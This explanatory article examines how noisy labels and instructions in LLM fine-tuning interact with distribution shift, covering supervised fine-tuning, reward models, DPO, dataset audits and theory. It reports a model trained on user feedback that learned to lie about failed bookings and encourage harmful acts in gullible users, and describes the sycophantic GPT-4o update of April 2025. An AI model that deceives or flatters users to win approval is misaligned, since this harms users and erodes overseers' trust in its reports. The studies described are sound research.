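# Label and Instruction Noise in Fine-Tuning, and Its Effect on Alignment Outside the Training Domain

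## Fine-tuning, noise and distribution shift

A language model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is the training that follows. A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes one that follows a question about the capital of France with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on instructions, example answers and judgements about which of two answers is better. They want a model that is helpful and truthful and avoids harm, and the field calls this work alignment.

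Many of the training examples are wrong. People misread questions, get tired, or believe false answers that are fluently written, and the models that write and label part of the data make mistakes too (the next section gives measured rates). Developers also use the finished model on questions unlike those it was trained on, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Noise and shift can each lower accuracy on their own. The question here is whether they compound, so that a wrong label does more damage when the model is used outside the domain the label came from.

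### One preference pair, four methods

In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and vinegar for cleaning. Answer A is short and correctly says no, because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but wrongly recommends the mixture for bathroom tiles. An annotator who picks A over B creates a preference pair, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one.

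Supervised fine-tuning uses only A. The model, written π, receives the question x and learns to reproduce the answer y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here adds up how improbable the model found each token of the answer:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum leaves out the tokens of the question, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to answer questions and not to write them. If a noisy instruction is in the data, the model doesn't learn to imitate its garbled text, but it does learn to give the paired answer in response to it. The loss also doesn't measure the quality of the answer, so if the data contained B instead of A, the model would learn B just as readily.

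Reward modelling uses both answers. A reward model is a language model refitted to produce a single number, the score r(x, y) of answer y to question x. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 73%. When the annotator picks A, training minimises −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), which is 0.31 here, by widening the gap. If the annotator had clicked on B by mistake, the loss at the same scores would be 1.31 and training would push the scores together.

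In reinforcement learning the reward model stands in for the annotator. The language model writes fresh answers to the bleach question, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. The constant β sets the penalty for moving. A and B no longer appear anywhere in this stage; whatever the annotator decided about them survives only in the reward model's scores. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward directly, and then a faulty checker is what produces wrong labels.

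Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, goes from the pair to the language model with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form: π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the question. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same question, so that term cancels, and the loss for the pair becomes

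L = −log σ( β log[π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x)/π₀(B | x)] )

At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then quadruples A's probability and halves B's, with β at 0.5, the expression inside σ rises to about 1.04 and the loss falls to 0.30.

The gradient of this loss has a weight that grows as the model's ranking of the pair disagrees more with the label. In the example, the weight is 0.26. Flipping the label would raise it to 0.74, so a wrong label on this correctly ranked pair gets almost three times the weight of a right one. The section on theory covers how many such flips affect the learned preference. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) treats DPO as one of a family of losses that apply different functions to the same margin, including a squared loss (IPO) and a hinge loss (SLiC).

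### Kinds of noise and where they come from

Labels are noisy when they differ from those a chosen reference standard would give, and the noise rate is the share of examples on which they differ. The standard might be a panel of experts or a checkable fact. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses a large reward model and treats its scores as correct by definition. Chemistry settles the bleach question, but many questions have no comparable standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Whether the second user's vote is noise depends on whose preference the researcher has adopted as the standard.

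The simplest errors are random flips, which affect every pair with the same probability ε regardless of its content. Accidental misclicks are close to this. Researchers also introduce random flips deliberately because they are easy to generate. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) swap chosen and rejected answers at random, and acknowledge that such synthetic errors may not resemble real ones.

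Real slips are often less independent than the definition requires. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early InstructGPT models, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of nine answers makes 36 pairs, and if an annotator puts the best answer last, that one slip reverses eight of them.

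Other flips are more likely when two answers are close in quality. An honest annotator can easily rank the bleach pair but will often misrank two correct answers that differ only in a turn of phrase. Gao and colleagues and Im and Li model this with the same formula. If r* is true quality, the annotator picks the better answer A over B with probability σ((r*(A) − r*(B))/γ), where a larger γ means a less reliable annotator. With γ at 1, a quality gap of 2 produces a wrong label 12% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 does so 45% of the time. A reward model that labels pairs behaves similarly if its scores equal true quality plus a bell-shaped random error, since the label flips whenever the errors outweigh the gap. In both cases, the better answer is still preferred more than half the time, however small the gap.

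Systematic errors depend on what the answers contain, so a model can learn them as a pattern. Annotators short of time or expertise may favour longer answers, or fluent wrong ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists these habits as verbosity bias and confidence bias. Hiring more annotators with the same habits would only reinforce the errors. Length then becomes a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Models used as judges can have similar biases.

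A single annotator can produce both random and systematic label errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) models the preference score as depending on the rater's state at the time of judging, so a reward model fits an average over the states in the data. If those states vary independently around a stable preference, they act as extra label noise. But if most raters are tired when they reach the long answers, the labels are biased in one direction.

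Instructions can also contain errors. A user's typos, a poor translation or a script that cuts text short can reduce the bleach question to "is it safe to mix". The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. This removes the worst cases, but the data still includes examples where annotators guessed the user's meaning.

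A clear instruction can also be paired with an answer that doesn't match it. Suppose a faulty script pairs the bleach question with good advice on descaling a kettle. Every sentence of the answer is true, but supervised fine-tuning will still teach the model to give it to someone who asked about bleach. Annotators produce subtler mismatches. They wrote some of the InstructGPT demonstrations in response to prompts that customers had submitted, and the InstructGPT paper acknowledges that annotators may have misunderstood what a user intended. Models that generate instructions and answers can produce both faults at scale.

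### Kinds of shift

The most familiar shift is a change of prompts or topics, as when a model trained on household questions is asked about tax law or asked a question in Welsh. The standard for a good answer stays the same. New questions are not always a shift. The InstructGPT researchers split their data by user, so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets, but all the prompts came from the same source, so accuracy on such a test is in-domain accuracy. Yang and colleagues call a test set out-of-domain when both its prompts and its answers come from a different distribution.

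Annotation conventions can change while the questions stay the same. If one project tells its annotators to reward brevity and another tells them to reward full explanations, the same pair of responses can get opposite labels without either label being a mistake. Within the InstructGPT project, annotators put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Such a change complicates any study of noise, because a label that was clean by the training rules may be wrong by the test rules. Public preference datasets tend to differ in several ways at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) tests reward models across datasets whose prompts, answer styles and annotation protocols may all differ, so a fall in accuracy there cannot be traced to a single cause.

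The model being fine-tuned causes the remaining shift. Annotators compared answers that it wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the model, its answers drift away from those the annotators saw, and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimised model's answers.

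Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels on the original answers do not help once the model's answers have changed. The reward model that best predicts preferences between the original answers is generally not the one that best predicts preferences between the later answers, and training on even unlimited data about the original answers still produces the first. Their argument assumes that no version of the reward model can match human judgement exactly. It holds even if every label is correct, so it concerns distribution shift alone.

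Unlike a change of topic, such as a move to tax questions, this shift depends on the reward model's errors, because reinforcement learning moves the model towards answers that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. If flipped labels have led the reward model to give cheerful cleaning tips high scores, training will make the model produce more of them. The KL penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and developers can also collect new comparisons on its current answers.

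DPO has a similar problem because the preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes during training, and often another model wrote them. When that other model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the chosen answers to reduce the difference between the two models.

### The extra cost of noise under shift

For reward models and DPO, accuracy usually means the share of held-out pairs on which the model ranks the better answer higher. The extra harm from noise under distribution shift is the accuracy lost out of domain minus the accuracy lost in domain from the same noise. The numbers below are invented.

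| Training labels | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75% | 68% |
| Noisy | 70% | 60% |
| Cost of noise | 5 points | 8 points |

The extra cost is 8 − 5 = 3 percentage points. A negative value would mean that noise did less damage away from home.

All four measurements are necessary. A researcher who tested only the noisy model would see it fall from 70% to 60% and might blame noise for all 10 points, although the clean model loses 7 under the same shift. One who compared the two models only out of domain would find an 8-point gap and could not tell that 5 of those points are present without any shift. Le and colleagues come close to the full design. They train a strong reward model (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the teacher), train another of the same size on the original labels, and test across datasets. However, their transfer scores subtract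 the teacher's accuracy, so they measure whether the student beats its teacher on unfamiliar data, not how much accuracy the student loses because of the teacher's errors.

The test labels also need care, because errors in them can hide a real effect. If 20% of the out-of-domain test labels are randomly flipped, the measured accuracies there become 60.8% and 56%, and the measured drop from noise shrinks from 8 points to 4.8. The extra drop outside the training domain is then −0.2 points.

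Results near the floor or ceiling of a test can mislead in the same way. Guessing gets half of all pairs right. Suppose noise lowers a model's accuracy from 75% to 65% in domain and from 54% to 51% out of domain. Subtracting the in-domain drop from the out-of-domain drop gives −7 points, as if shift had made noise less harmful. But out of domain, noise removed 3 of the clean model's 4 points above chance, or 75%, compared with 40% in domain. A test so easy that both models score 98% can't show the effect of noise either. Reporting the drop as a share of above-chance accuracy is a useful check for floor effects. In the table above, both this measure and subtraction show a larger effect out of domain, where noise removes 44% of above-chance accuracy, compared with 20% in domain.

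Chance variation is a more common problem, because the extra drop combines the errors of four measurements. If each measurement uses 1,000 test pairs and the four are independent, the standard error of the extra drop is about 2.9 points, nearly as large as the 3-point drop itself. Scoring both models on the same pairs usually reduces the standard error, and variation between training runs increases it.

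## How much noise real data contain, and what user ratings did to a deployed model

Researchers commonly put the noise rate of preference data at 20 to 40%. Gao and colleagues tabulated many of the measurements behind that range. Crowd workers had noise rates of 19 to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Language models acting as judges had rates of 15 to 36% on MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and the summarisation dataset TL;DR, and about 41% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. Reward models had rates of 21 to 37%. The measurements come from papers published in 2023 and 2024, so they describe the judges and reward models of that time.

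The table lists a labeller, a dataset and an original paper for each rate, but not the standard for counting a label as wrong. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. Papers that cite these rates can easily omit that definition. For example, *PORT* (2026), which proposes a noise-tolerant way of training on preference pairs, cites 20 to 40% as the share of annotations with labelling errors.

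Agreement between annotators is easier to measure than error, but it doesn't translate directly into a noise rate. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite findings that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs and that OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another on 72.6%. The InstructGPT annotators therefore disagreed on 27.4%, which would be the noise rate only if one annotator in each pair were always right. If both make independent errors at rate ε, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and 27.4% disagreement implies an ε of about 16%. The true rate could also be higher than 27.4%, because two annotators who both favor long answers will often agree and both be wrong.

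### Audits of preference datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's predictions and flags the labels that look wrong.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
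| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Labels were flagged when they conflicted with a model's prediction, and no person checked the flags. A conflict can mean that the label is wrong or that the choice was hard to predict. A model that could not predict the labels at all would contradict about half of them, so the figure for SHP may reflect the model's limits as much as bad labels. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, poses a further problem because an answer can win its pair and still be poor, yet Pan and colleagues appear to have treated chosen and rejected answers as separate samples. They study reward models that rate one answer at a time, and their sample count is about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues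 list.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, measured how often that happens. For the harmless part of HH-RLHF, crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful output and then marked the more harmful of two answers. The researchers read a random tenth of the answers judged less harmful, 4,200 in total. Only 11.8% met their standard for an acceptable answer, which was to refuse for safety reasons or explain why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question, and 43.7% were plainly harmful.

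The researchers did not dispute the crowd workers' choices. Someone who preferred gibberish to a racist answer labelled the pair correctly, and a reward model can learn from that comparison. But supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which often precedes DPO, would teach the model to write gibberish. So whether the data are noisy depends on the training method as well as the annotator. Some of the prompts meant to be provocative were also out of place, such as one about whether time flows only forward.

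The same audit found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the prompts of the harmless part, and "American" and "young" more often in the prompts of the helpful part. Even if every label were right, a model could learn from such data that the mention of a religion signals a hostile prompt, which would be a spurious feature when users ask ordinary questions about religion. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on HH-RLHF with DPO, they found exaggerated caution that varied between demographic groups.

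Human checks of labels written by language models can be much smaller. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, three votes from language models decided the label for each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a unanimous vote. Four people then judged 50 of the kept pairs and 50 of the discarded ones. They reached a consensus on 31 of the kept pairs and agreed with the models on 24 of those (77.4%). They reached a consensus on 19 of the discarded pairs and agreed with the models on 11 of those (57.9%). The apparent error rate for unanimous labels was therefore 23%, though with only 31 pairs the true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 89%.

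### Disagreement and error

The four people reached no consensus on the other 50 grammar pairs, so there was no human standard for judging the models wrong. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), examines the causes of such disagreements. It uses two datasets, MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

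The researchers drew up a list of causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers tested the list on 50 more from each. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, in 38% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting contributed to 20% and 32%. The request was unclear in 20% and 22%, which makes these cases of instruction noise. For example, one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Factual mistakes and other defects in the answers, which one annotator may have missed or taken less seriously than another, contributed to 14% and 24%.

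Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. Their evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they inferred the causes by reading the pairs and did not ask the annotators. They would mistake a careless click on two answers of different length for a disagreement about length. Still, when annotators' tastes do differ on a pair, it has no single correct label, so a noise rate that counts every dissenting vote as an error will be too high.

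The cause of a disagreement also affects what happens when other people use the model. A misclick is wrong for everybody, and more annotators would outvote it. If the request was unclear, a majority vote picks one reading, but people elsewhere may mean the other. Disagreements can also come from taste. Suppose 60% of annotators like long answers, so the majority label favours length. In a population where only 40% do, that label is wrong for most users even though no annotator made a mistake. In the terms used earlier, the standard has shifted, and cleaning the training labels would not help.

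Standard reward models score disputed pairs much like pairs on which annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's scores after combining the annotators' votes. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.22 points when they disagreed. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards one side of a dispute almost as strongly as towards an answer everyone preferred. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who audited only that release would have underestimated how common such pairs are.

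*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites further work in which the annotators' demographics and how researchers handled disagreement changed the trained model's behaviour. This is relevant when a model moves to new users, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

Subjective questions also limit how well any labelling process can score. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels that language models produced with human guidance matched human-verified labels on 87% of objective questions and 77% of subjective ones. Trained annotators often could not say with confidence which answer was better.

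Some apparent noise comes from people judging by a standard other than the researcher's. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), a robotics paper, people compared recordings of a simulated hand handling a pen. Their preferences contradicted the task's official reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random clicking would contradict it in about 50% of cases, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the 60% figure. The paper treats the official reward as the truth, but the annotators may have valued something else in the movement.

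People also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one annotator had rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons. In 44 of these, the prompt and answer were identical. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no real opinion to report. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. In another 14 cases, the researchers thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot, based on whichever aspect of the answer stood out at the time.

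The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where an annotator rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn this sensitivity to wording along with the judgement of harm, and fail when users phrase requests differently. When people have no opinion, their ratings contain no preference that a model could apply in other domains.

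These inconsistencies do not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

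### Flipping the labels that ten reward models disputed

Few developers can afford to have every pair judged repeatedly. Wang and colleagues used reward models instead. They trained ten on the HH-RLHF pairs, each time in a different order, and then computed for every pair the average of

r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

over the ten models. They call this the preference strength. A negative value means that the models score the rejected answer higher on average, even though they trained on the opposite label. About a quarter of the training pairs had negative values.

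The extremes are easy to interpret. When a user asked how to study efficiently, the annotator preferred the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice, and that pair had a strength of −5.86. The strength was 9.16 for a pair containing a refusal to reveal a singer's home address and an answer that complied, and 0.003 for two almost interchangeable questions about a running routine. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel a validation set, which they divided by strength into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the group with the highest strengths, 54.4% of the pairs near zero and 16.4% of the group with the lowest strengths.

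They then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The remaining six tenths gave clear gains. Flipping the labels in the two weakest tenths raised accuracy. *RLTHF* (2025) tried a similar correction on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. DPO improved on the supervised starting model with both the original and the flipped labels, and improved more with the flipped ones.

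The original labels may not have been mistakes, even though flipping them helped. Suppose a quarter of the annotators sincerely preferred short answers. Ten models trained mostly on the majority's choices would give the minority's pairs negative strengths. A model trained on those pairs alone would do badly on a test that follows the majority, and flipping them would raise its score. Random misclicks would produce the same results. GPT-4 provides some outside evidence, but it may favor the same answers as the majority. If the disputed labels come from a minority, flipping them removes that minority's preferences from the data, and the model would serve populations with more such users less well. Wang and colleagues tested the flipped labels on validation data from the same dataset, so the experiment measures the gain in domain but not how much more harm noise does under distribution shift.

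### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings from ordinary users have a bias that an ensemble of reward models might miss, because most of the ratings may share it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started to restore the previous version the next day.

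The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI calls this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

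Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the training used these ratings too, so if users reward flattery, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in both.

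A thumbs-up for flattery accurately records what a user liked at that moment, but it is label noise by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. The error is systematic because it favours agreeable answers. How much the ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy is unknown, because OpenAI's posts describe several simultaneous changes but no version of the update trained without the thumbs signal.

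### Feedback from a few easily swayed users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this kind of training in simulation some months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. The same model generated those ratings in every setting but one, which used GPT-4o-mini. They trained the model over several rounds with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

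When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users tended to give it low ratings when they heard about the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In conversations that resembled therapy, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence approved of answers that supported them, and the model began to encourage these users.

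Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that all therapy users would respond this way, so they reduced the share to as little as 2%. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the gullible users while treating the others appropriately. In a further check, it did so even without an explicit statement that the users were gullible.

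The overall noise rate is a poor guide to the harm from systematic errors. Random noise at a rate of 2% would probably be negligible, since correct ratings of similar conversations would outnumber the flipped ones by 49 to 1. But here the bad ratings came from a group that the model could recognise, and most of that group's ratings were bad.

Williams and colleagues found that the behaviour also spread beyond the training conversations. It carried over consistently to other topics within a setting, such as from one kind of harmful habit to another, and often to different settings. Yet in the 2% experiment, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Whether the damage appeared outside the training domain therefore depended on which domain the researchers tested. The experiments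 involved no real users. They also included no matching model trained only on sound ratings, so the results don't measure how much extra harm noise causes outside the training domain.

Attempts to repair the training had mixed results. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model in the booking setting from lying about failed bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

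## Theory on when wrong labels cost more outside the training domain

Suppose that 80% of careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, and that random slips then flip a fraction ε of the labels. A recorded vote for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped. If p is the true share who prefer A, the recorded share is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.68. The noise multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2ε, reducing it from 0.30 to 0.18. The same answer stays ahead for any ε below one half. At one half, the labels favor each answer in a pair equally often.

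A smaller lead takes more data to detect. Chance error in a recorded share falls with the square root of the number of votes, so the data needed grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², to about 2.8 times as much at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. This rule is accurate when opinion is nearly even, but flips also make lopsided votes more variable, so for p = 0.8 the multiples are closer to 3.8 and 38.5.

Qiao and Low (2024) prove in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that, with unlimited data, randomly flipping labels does not reduce the accuracy of a two-class classifier if the probability of a flip, ε, is below one half. The best solution assigns probability 1 − ε to the correct class, so it still picks that class, though with less confidence than if the labels were clean.

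Real preference data rarely include hundreds of votes on the same pair, so a model can average out the errors only by treating similar pairs alike. A large enough model can instead fit each label separately, including the wrong ones.

The errors also need to be random. A dataset can have 20% noise overall while annotators mislabel about 16% of most examples but 60% of a recognisable tenth, such as those with long, fluent wrong answers. In that tenth, a true preference of 0.8 appears as 0.44, so most labels favour the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind would only strengthen the model's preference for it.

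If both conditions hold, changing the mix of familiar questions does not make noise more harmful, because the right answer still ranks first for every kind of question in the data. The formula does not guarantee this for unfamiliar kinds of question.

### A guarantee for DPO and related methods

Im and Li prove a version of this result for limited data and limited training. It applies to DPO and the related losses introduced earlier, under both random flips and errors concentrated on close pairs. They convert the errors on close pairs into an equivalent flip rate, so one theorem covers both. The conversion requires a correction, which is negligible in models with thousands of internal dimensions.

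The theorem applies to a simplified task. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of d numbers from its last layer. All embeddings have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, and they form two clusters around different directions. The right answer is one token for prompts in the first cluster and the opposite token for prompts in the second. Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

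Llama-3.1-8B's embeddings of short statements about personality fit this picture fairly well. The embeddings' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their mean cosine similarity to their cluster's average direction was 0.96. Embeddings of open-ended conversations with long answers may look quite different.

Let s measure how tight the clusters are relative to d, and let N be the number of training examples. With high probability, the share of fresh examples that the trained model misranks is at most

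c · exp(−d s² / (5(2 + s)))

where c is a constant, provided that the noise rate stays below one half by a margin of order ((2 + s)/s) · √(log N / N). With d = 512 and s = 1, the exponential is practically zero. With s = 0.25, it is about 0.06.

The noise rate appears only in the condition. Below the threshold, noise barely raises the error if the clusters are tight. As the rate approaches one half, the error rises almost linearly towards 50%. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(s²(1 − 2ε)²), which again contains the shrinkage factor, and halving the tightness quadruples this minimum. Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama models for two epochs (two passes through the data) and found curves of the predicted shape. The next section covers such measurements.

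The theorem is about error on fresh examples from the training distribution, so none of this covers distribution shift. But its geometry suggests how label noise could do more harm in other domains. Wrong labels tilt the boundary between the two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, no in-domain examples lie in the narrow wedge between the old boundary and the new one, so the tilt doesn't reduce accuracy there. Examples from another domain might lie in that wedge, and the tilt would change how the model classifies them.

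Im and Li expect the theorem to hold when the flip rate varies between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems safe only if the variation is unrelated to the embeddings. If the examples with 60% errors were all in one region of the sphere, most labels there would be flipped, and the average rate would not show it.

### Fitting every wrong label

Im and Li analyze training that is stopped early. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, instead study models trained until they reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. Signal features, which determine the correct label, can't explain a wrong one. To reproduce it, the model has to use nuisance features, which are properties of the input that don't affect the correct label.

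In the bleach example, suppose an annotator clicked on the dangerous answer by mistake. The model could fit that label by giving weight to the mention of bathroom tiles. That weight would hardly matter on most other cleaning questions, but it would affect nearly every answer if a tile shop used the model.

Their Theorem 1 puts a number on this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. The shift leaves signal features alone and adds an independent random amount to each nuisance feature, with mean νᵢ and spread σ. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses. The theorem has three conditions:

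1. Every nuisance weight in use has a size between τ and M.
2. The shift works against the weights on average: −Σ wᵢνᵢ is at least γ Σ|wᵢ|, for some positive γ.
3. Margins are small: no positive total exceeds τγk.

If C is the largest positive total, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Suppose τ = 0.5 and γ, M, σ and C are all 1. With 10 nuisance features, the shift lowers the total by at least 5 on average, while the largest total is only 1. The spread of this reduction is at most √10, or about 3.2, so Γ is 0.8 and the error is at least 0.55. With 100 nuisance features, the average reduction is at least 50 and the spread is at most 10, so Γ is 12 and the error is nearly 1. With two, the minimum average reduction equals the largest total, and the bound is zero. The harm grows with the number of nuisance features,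 k, because the average reduction grows in proportion to k but the spread grows only with √k. A corollary relaxes the third condition, so that the bound applies to whatever share of examples has small margins.

Noise isn't a variable in the theorem, but it affects whether the first condition holds. Sanyal and colleagues show that when a linear model fits randomly flipped labels with the smallest possible weights, at least one nuisance weight is likely to stay well above zero. They also ran simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% flips. More noise gave the classifier more and larger nuisance weights, and the effect grew with the size of the training set, since the same noise rate on more data means more wrong labels to fit. As a result, enlarging a noisy dataset lowered out-of-domain accuracy even as it raised in-domain accuracy. With clean labels, both rose. Penalising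 large weights improved both accuracies, but at every penalty strength the larger noisy datasets still had lower out-of-domain accuracy.

The guaranteed error depends heavily on the second condition. In these simulations, the researchers inspected the trained weights and then moved each nuisance feature against its own weight. A natural shift would not be chosen to oppose the weights. If each of the 100 nuisance features in the example moved by 1 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel. γ would be only about 0.1 even when the total effect opposed the prediction, and the guaranteed error would drop from nearly 100% to 8%.

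Sanyal and colleagues respond that exact cancellation is unlikely and that partial opposition is enough. They varied the angle between the shift and the direction opposite the weights, and found that in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy moved in opposite directions below 45° and together as the angle approached 90°. But in 299 dimensions, a random direction is typically within a few degrees of 90°. The theorem therefore shows how much harm an unfavorable shift can do, but experiments are needed to find out how often such shifts occur.

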